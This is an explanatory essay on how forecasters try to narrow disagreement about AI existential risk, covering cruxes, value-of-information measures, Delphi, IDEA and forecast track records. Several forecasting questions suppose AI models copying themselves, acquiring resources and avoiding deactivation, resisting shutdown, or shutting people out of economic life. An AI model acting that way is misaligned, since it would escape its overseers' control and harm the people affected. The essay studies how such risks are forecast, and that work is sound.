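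Keeping a forecast unchanged can also be reasonable. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the participants learned few new facts about the future of AI from reading and talking. They did learn that thoughtful people disagreed with them, but that is a reason to change a forecast only for someone who trusts those people's judgement, and the two groups mostly didn't trust each other's. One sceptic did double a forecast because most other participants had given higher ones, but still finished below their own initial figure.

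The worried participants did not predict very reliably what would change their minds. Many expected the adoption of particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. But during the two-month study, a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially because politicians and the public had started paying attention.

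## How to find questions whose answers would change minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the matter in dispute. The 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent much of their eight weeks looking for cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that people would not have to wait until 2100 to learn who was right.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a procedure to find these questions. Someone proposes an event that might happen by 2030, and the organisers word it so that both sides should later agree whether it did. Each participant then gives three probabilities: that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, that the near-term event happens, and that AI causes such a catastrophe *if* the event happens. The researchers use these to calculate the probability of catastrophe the participant should give if the event doesn't happen. They rank the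 questions by how much the answers would change participants' probabilities of catastrophe. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

### How far one person expects to move

Suppose Ana gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 35% if one did. Her present forecast must equal the weighted average of her two possible future forecasts:

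20% = 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × x, so x is about 13.6%.

If Ana says that a "no" would leave her at 20%, she is contradicting herself. Some sets of answers are incoherent whatever the value of x. For example, if she gave the event a 60% chance and still said that a "yes" would move her to 35%, the "yes" branch alone would contribute 21%, which is more than her total of 20%.

Ignoring direction, Ana expects to move by 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 6.4, or 9 percentage points. Each branch contributes 4.5 points. The contributions are always equal because a coherent forecaster expects possible rises and falls to cancel out.

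The study's own measure, *value of information* (VOI), replaces percentage points with a logarithmic distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With C for the near-term event and U for the catastrophe,

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)).

A question's value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a person expects its answer to improve their logarithmic score on the main question. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this measure because they think a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. With logarithms to base 10, Ana's VOI is 0.3 × 0.0264 + 0.7 × 0.0062, or about 0.012.

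That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the VOI of a crystal ball that would tell Ana for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 20%, the crystal ball is worth 0.217, so Ana's question is worth 5.6% of it. Dividing also makes the two groups easier to compare, because someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain that the catastrophe won't happen, and the crystal ball would be worth only 0.0034 to them.

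A question can have no value. In the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3% and the chance of a certain pattern of AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15%. Eve would have stayed at 3% if the attacks happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) was zero.

An alarming event can also have a low VOI if people think it very unlikely. The median sceptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second far larger than the first, but they saw only a 0.25% chance of that happening. The researchers call such events "red flags" and list them separately.

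Because these are conditional forecasts, they don't isolate what an event would cause. A participant might become more worried after the US government passed strict AI rules because they think only alarming AI would have led the government to act.

### How far two people expect to converge

Ben is a sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance. He gives Ana's event a 10% chance and would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 4% if it happened, so he should lower that estimate to about 0.7% if it didn't.

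| | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If the event happens | 35% | 4% | 31 |
| If it doesn't | 13.6% | 0.7% | 12.9 |

Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability for the event, but Ana says 30% and Ben says 10%. The study takes the geometric mean of their odds, √(3/7 × 1/9), which corresponds to a probability of 17.9%. The expected gap is then 0.179 × 31 + 0.821 × 12.9, or 16.1 points, about 15% smaller than the current gap.

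*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is the same calculation on the logarithmic scale. If a and b are the two people's forecasts and w is the pooled probability of a "yes",

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = D now − (w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no).

D simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. For Ana and Ben, D is now 0.265 and the VOD is 0.058, so the question would remove 22% of their disagreement on this scale. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

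But Ana and Ben each expect the other's forecast to change. Using Ana's 30% probability for the event, the expected gap is 18.3 points, and all of the narrowing comes from Ben becoming more worried. Using Ben's 10%, it is 14.7 points, and all of it comes from Ana becoming less worried. If they gave the event the same probability, the expected gap could not be smaller than 19 points, because each person's forecast would on average stay where it is. The same is true of the logarithmic measure. So if two coherent people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together.

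### What the two groups would learn from

The best near-term crux was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that leading models could effectively plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, one of the two versions of this question would narrow the disagreement more than any other near-term question. The runner-up was the best question for only seven pairs.

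The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how little even this question would do:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. If the chance of a "yes" is 22%, their pooled estimate, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which is where the study's headline figure of about 5% comes from. The expected gap would hardly shrink if we used Yael's own odds of a "yes" instead.

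Both would move in the same direction rather than toward each other. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and people like Yael become somewhat less worried. Some worried participants said a "yes" would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could detect dangerous abilities in time.

The next table gives the median value of several questions to each group, as a percentage of the value of a crystal ball.

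| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely to exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
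| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Each group's most informative near-term question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such people would change their minds only if they had learned something important. That is sensible, but it makes these questions poor at resolving the dispute. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the worried participants' median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One sceptic wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

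The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent crux. A worried participant under the alias Riley started at 30% and would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried, but rise to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with Riley was close to zero and would stay there either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, so the expected gap grew from 30 points to about 33.

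Near-term economic growth didn't matter to the median participant in either group. Some saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and others pointed out that the US economy had previously grown by 4% a year. But the worried group's most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

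Another question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't, and the worried group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which the forecasters Alexander describes had thought unlikely. Participants who kept to their 2023 answers would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe in response, even if the result surprised them.

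The exact rankings are not very reliable. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from each group's answers, they found that most of the order among the sceptics' questions was noise, though the top question beat each of the others in about three quarters of the samples. Some low scores may also reflect poor wording. A question about published examples of AI pursuing instrumental goals scored zero, although both groups considered such goals important. One participant complained that everything depended on who judged what counted as an example.

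### Why one question is unlikely to close a large gap

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can coherently give at most a 10% chance that a near-term event will raise their estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance that it will raise their estimate to 20%, because 0.5% × 20% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic must therefore expect their estimate to stay roughly the same, however good the question is.

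The worried person would then have to change their forecast the most, and they can't expect to move downwards on average either. If someone at 20% has an even chance of getting an answer that moves them to 1%, the other answer must move them to 39%. An event by 2030 would have to be extraordinarily informative about the rest of the century to justify such different forecasts.

The two sides must also disagree about the event's probability while roughly agreeing about what it would mean for the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which one person puts extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which one puts at 1% and the other at 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement about extinction. In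 the 2022 tournament, however, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI while disagreeing about extinction.

People may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine an AI that defies governments, while a sceptic may imagine a minor incident that barely meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts then reflect what they already believed.

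These arguments don't rule out better questions, and a series of events could close more of the gap than any single event. But VOI and VOD rely on people's predictions of how they will react to the answers, and nobody can check those predictions until the answers are known.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise their estimate. Assuming it had happened, they named another for a later date, and then usually a third. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability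 of what follows.

The interviews yielded 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising. They also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions about events by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

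The comparison is biased towards the trees, however. The same eight superforecasters had helped to select the interview questions for informativeness, whereas the researchers chose the others for popularity. People on forecasting sites usually pick questions that interest them, not ones that would tell them most about extinction. There were also so few raters that one strong opinion can raise a question's average enough to put it at the top.

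One such question ranked first for 2030 among both the superforecasters and a separate group of worried experts. It was about AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, a "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by about 13 and the experts' by about two. The superforecasters' average estimate was initially 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%, so a "yes" would probably reduce the ratio between the two estimates but widen the gap in percentage points.

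Guessing which questions other people would find informative proved hard. To save the experts' time, the researchers had five colleagues who knew the experts' views choose questions on their behalf. The experts found those questions no more informative than the rest. Their second-ranked question for 2030, about AI making purchases by itself, was one the researchers had drawn at random from those that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had ranked in the bottom half.

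The method also takes a lot of labor, since it needs skilled interviewers, question writers and hours of forecasting. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. They also found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, although less dramatic, more likely ones might have been more informative.

### Double crux

Two people can look for a crux without calculating anything. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversation method called double crux. Each person looks for beliefs that support their position and would change their mind if proved false. They then look for one that they disagree about and that matters to both, and discuss it instead of the original dispute.

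Suppose Ana thinks AI will escape human control because training can't reliably give it safe goals, and Ben is confident that people will keep control because he thinks training can. They could look for evidence about training instead of arguing about extinction. If Ben's confidence really comes from thinking people can always switch an AI off, evidence about training won't change his mind, and they need to look for a different question.

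In a perfect double crux, as in the invented example of explosive growth, two people disagree about one event and agree on everything that follows from it. The METR question was much weaker, because Blake's forecast would be almost the same whatever METR found. The paired calls in the adversarial collaboration had a similar aim to double crux, but they didn't produce a question that came close to settling the dispute. This is some evidence that such questions are hard to find, but it isn't a test of double crux, because the participants weren't asked to use that method.

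The case for double crux rests mainly on the experience of people who teach and use it. There seems to be no published experiment comparing it with ordinary discussion, or measuring whether it brings people's forecasts about AI closer together. But it takes little effort to try, and two people can use it to discover that they have been arguing about a question whose answer wouldn't change either person's mind.

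### Whether AI forecasters can help

AI models could test thousands of possible cruxes cheaply if they could make good conditional forecasts. They did badly at this in the Forecasting Research Institute's test and, as Alexander describes it, seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. In November 2026 the experts he interviewed thought AI was still worse at this than the best superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts by AI, and the institute expects results from a new benchmark within months.

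AI could also explore more combinations of events than a human panel could. Ten yes-or-no events, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations. A model might separate what an event causes from what merely accompanies it by comparing combinations that differ only in that event. At least one company is trying something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

Even a model that made excellent conditional forecasts would identify the questions that would change its own forecast, whereas Ana and Ben need questions that would change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues' experience suggests that even well-informed stand-ins may choose badly. McCaslin and colleagues propose a more modest use for language models, which is to help generate and filter the questions. People on each side could then make the conditional forecasts themselves.

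## Which methods have brought estimates closer together

Estimates can move closer together without becoming more accurate. Suppose Ana gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 1%, and a month later both say 5%. They may have shared information that one of them lacked, or an event may have settled a question on which they disagreed. But they may also have learned that most people around them say 5% and felt awkward about standing apart. In that case, their agreement is no reason to think that 5% is a better estimate than 20% or 1%.

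A study's design can help separate these causes. Private answers reduce the pressure to conform, and a comparison group that has no discussion shows how much the news alone would have changed people's minds. Researchers have to score the new estimates against what happens to learn whether they are better. They also have to track who drops out, because a panel's answers will move closer together if people with unusual views leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

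### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually two or three times. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method during the Cold War. In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire they ranged from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2. Nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate.

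In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that tested Delphi on questions with known answers. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They also beat ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies. However, many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions rather than experts forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

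Delphi can improve accuracy if the people who are most wrong change their answers the most. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people say 90, 110 and 400. If the third person sees the other answers and drops to 150, the average falls from 200 to about 117. But when the outlier is right, the same process moves the average away from the truth.

People also move towards a majority view that doesn't exist. In a Delphi study about the goals of a school of education, around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told participants that the panel had rated a made-up goal highly. Participants had rated the goal low before, but in the next round they rated it above average. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland. When students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer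 together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied the Delphi method to 24 kinds of AI risk, surveying 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers, read other experts' anonymous comments, and could change their ratings.

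Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. "Catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. These figures are therefore not estimates of the probability of extinction or of the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

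Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final judgements without measuring how far the panel moved between rounds, so the study can't show whether Delphi brought the experts closer together. Even a measured change would be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires already contained each person's previous answers, which took no effort to leave unchanged, and 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds.

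The uncertainty range around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average. It does not mean that most experts gave answers between those figures. If half the members of a large panel said 1% and the other half said 42%, the average would be 21.5% and the range around it would be narrow.

The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable to the risks and who was responsible for them. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating on a five-point scale as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in their supplement) were exactly on it. Among the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The definition accounts for part of this difference. When the median is "extremely", the top of the scale, at least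 half of the answers must be exactly on it, which isn't true of a median in the middle of the scale.

Saeri and colleagues, who did not set a consensus standard for severity, found that experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had already tried adversarial collaboration on the risk of extinction from AI, and most of the gap between estimates remained.

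### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds direct discussion to Delphi. Each person first studies the question and gives a private estimate, usually the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The group then sees everyone's answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who encourages people to share evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Afterwards each person makes a second private estimate and the organiser combines them mathematically, so nobody has to agree or announce a change of mind in front of the others.

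Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 physical and biological measurements that other scientists would later make. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Both became more accurate after the discussion, partly because it removed ambiguity in the questions. This is better evidence than Dalkey and Helmer's bomb study because the researchers scored the answers. However, the reef questions had outcomes within months, and participants had some past data to start from.

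There seems to be no published study that uses IDEA to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. The 2022 persuasion tournament followed similar steps in a similar order, and it barely changed either side's estimates. Neither that result nor IDEA's successes on the reef show whether IDEA would work here, though its trained facilitators and smaller groups might help.

### A public event at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why highly advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

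Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and the question set no date. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Among those 89, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

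How much people moved depended on how much they had previously heard or read about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

When people arrived at the event, their estimates had no significant relationship with how familiar they were with the subject. When they left, those who knew less about it tended to give higher estimates, so the event had opened a gap between newcomers and the well-read.

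A simple explanation is that the well-read had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Someone who raises an estimate each time they hear the same argument is counting the same evidence more than once. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, for example that AI trained on human writing might understand human values well. But only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to support much of an explanation. People also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, so someone surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known only "a little".

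Confidence also rose, with 31 people becoming more confident on a five-point scale and seven becoming less so. The rise was largest among newcomers. Kestin and Soares think the link between higher estimates and greater confidence suggests that people really changed their minds. Social influence could equally explain it, since the students in Zurich also became more confident as their estimates moved closer together. The Harvard survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it.

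The study had no comparison group or later survey, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed to the changes, as opposed to the atmosphere in the room, or whether the changes lasted. It also didn't test accuracy. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who haven't sought out the subject may revise their estimates less. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment in which American adults read about AI's rapid development. They then expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy and the economy hardly changed. The experiment concerned jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about views on extinction.

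### What adversarial collaborators say about their own beliefs

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* is the only systematic attempt so far to ask scholars how working with an opponent affected them. The researchers contacted 87 people from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Of this small group, about ten people (34%) reported a change in beliefs, seven (24%) reported none and twelve (41%) said it was complicated.

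The question was whether "either of you" had changed, so some of the ten may have been talking mainly about their opponents. Nobody recorded beliefs before the projects started. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a joint study, so the replies leave out people whose collaborations had collapsed. No respondent said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five thought that their opponents should have changed more than they did. Scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, but the answers are still not a reliable measure of whether the two sides' views moved closer together.

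Many of those who called the matter complicated had learned under what conditions each theory held. One said the work had shown when a collaborator's intuition was right and when their own was. Two people can finish such a project understanding their dispute better but almost as confident in their own theories as they were before.

The more recent *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did report convergence between two groups of researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. One question was whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live. Language models organised the competing claims and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined into two and registered in advance. People did overestimate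 more in that case, and after the two sides saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

The study had no comparison with an ordinary collaboration, so it can't show that the language models helped. The two sides could also run an experiment and see the result, which probably mattered more. The participants in the 2023 project on AI risk had the conversation but no such result, because no experiment can show in two months whether humanity will survive until 2100.

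### Forecasts that events have settled

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing about whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky did. In February 2022 they published forecasts of whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

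In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. That settled the question, but it is only weak evidence of who understands AI better. If Christiano's forecast is taken as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, the onlooker should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, because both had expected failure.

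Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeover of progress by AI from 30% to 50%. Those are large updates, but they concern how soon and how abruptly AI advances. There seem to be no matching forecasts of catastrophe from the two of them before and after the Olympiad, so nobody can say whether the result brought their estimates of that risk closer together.

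The participants in the 2022 tournament had forecast the same achievement, along with scores on three standard tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
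| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. Together they are something closer to one piece of evidence than four, so they favour the experts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios.

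The AI questions were also only part of the record, and the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was about 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

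The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their forecasts of existential risk, and found almost no correlation. So the results don't show whether sceptics' or worried experts' views of 2100 deserve more trust.

The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. People's separate errors partly cancelled out, so accuracy improved without anyone changing their mind. A method that made people agree by copying one another would bring their estimates closer together but lose this advantage.

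### A year of changes in LEAP

LEAP, the institute's regular panel, offers a rare chance to see the same people answer the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9. Panellists divided their probability among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level that each group expected:

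| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", as did the experts. Over the same months, however, the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

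Individual forecasts moved in both directions more than these averages show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute ran no debate between the groups, so news about AI is the most likely cause of the overall rise. But the institute also publishes the panel's forecasts, and some panellists may have changed their answers because they read them.

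Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, but a shorter-term question in the same survey shows why agreement should not be taken for accuracy. Panellists forecast how long a software task the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The medians were similar, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's median for the end of the year and close to the other two, with more than seven months left.

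### Whether the changes reached forecasts of catastrophe

People who agree about the size of AI's impact may still disagree about its danger, because a technology can be as important as electricity and do mostly good. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

LEAP has no 2025 forecasts of catastrophe to compare with the later ones. When readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* asked about risk in November 2025, a team member replied that the institute usually studied it in separate projects but would include some questions in future waves, which it did in 2026. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, lower than the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament. But the groups consisted of different people, so the lower figure doesn't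 show that experts have become less worried.

LEAP's conditional forecasts suggest that even a large change in someone's view of AI progress would have a modest effect on their risk estimate. The median expert's figures for 2050 are 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If someone who accepts these figures and considers only those two cases doubles their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20%, their overall estimate rises only from 1.4% to 1.8%. A sceptic could therefore accept that AI is improving much faster than they had thought and still be far below a worried researcher's estimate of 20%.

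Experts and superforecasters already give similar estimates for smaller disasters, such as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups think that if one happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. They disagree more about what would follow. In written explanations that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, some forecasters expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less hopeful. If a smaller disaster happens, it will settle whether one would occur, but each side may still read it as support for its own view of the larger risk.

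No published study seems to have brought two groups that started far apart on AI catastrophe close together on that question. No change has been measured with Delphi, and no study has used IDEA on this subject. The Harvard event raised estimates but did not reconcile opposing camps. LEAP's panellists converged on a different question, the size of AI's impact.

### Agreement without equal credences

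People can find common ground without bringing their probability estimates closer together. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, even though the two works seem to describe different worlds.

Their authors nevertheless agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems for now. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists (roughly, AI that can match people at everything), and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be one. They also wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to have enough expertise to notice if AI began to improve itself rapidly in secret.

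Much of this agreement is conditional, so people who share it can still make very different forecasts. Suppose two people both think that strong AGI, if it arrives by 2035, has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving by then, and the other thinks 3%. The first must then put the risk of a catastrophe from strong AGI arriving by 2035 at 18% and the second at 0.9%, a twentyfold difference.

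The statement was written so that both sides could sign it, and no one measured their credences before and after, so it isn't evidence that their estimates moved closer together. Its practical value is in the policies. Someone whose estimate is 0.9% may want companies to report dangerous behaviour because it would help with ordinary accidents and fraud, while someone whose estimate is 18% wants the same reports as an early warning of losing control.

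## Objections to a single probability, and what might replace it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped to write that joint statement, think governments should not base policy on anyone's p(doom). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without evidence. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly likewise owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's probability isn't one unless the forecaster can justify it.

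Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, derive the figure from a trusted model, or ask people to rely on the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for forecasts of human extinction by AI, though they don't object to making such forecasts for research or to guide private decisions.

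### Past cases and models

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, and that AI is an extreme case rather than a unique one. They suggest that using different past data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%, whereas the choice can change an estimate for AI by a factor of hundreds. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

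The best answer is that parts of the question do have a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, which include some of the steps towards a catastrophe. Harford points out that AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, also covers losses as small as a thousand lives, which people can observe and from which they might learn something about larger losses.

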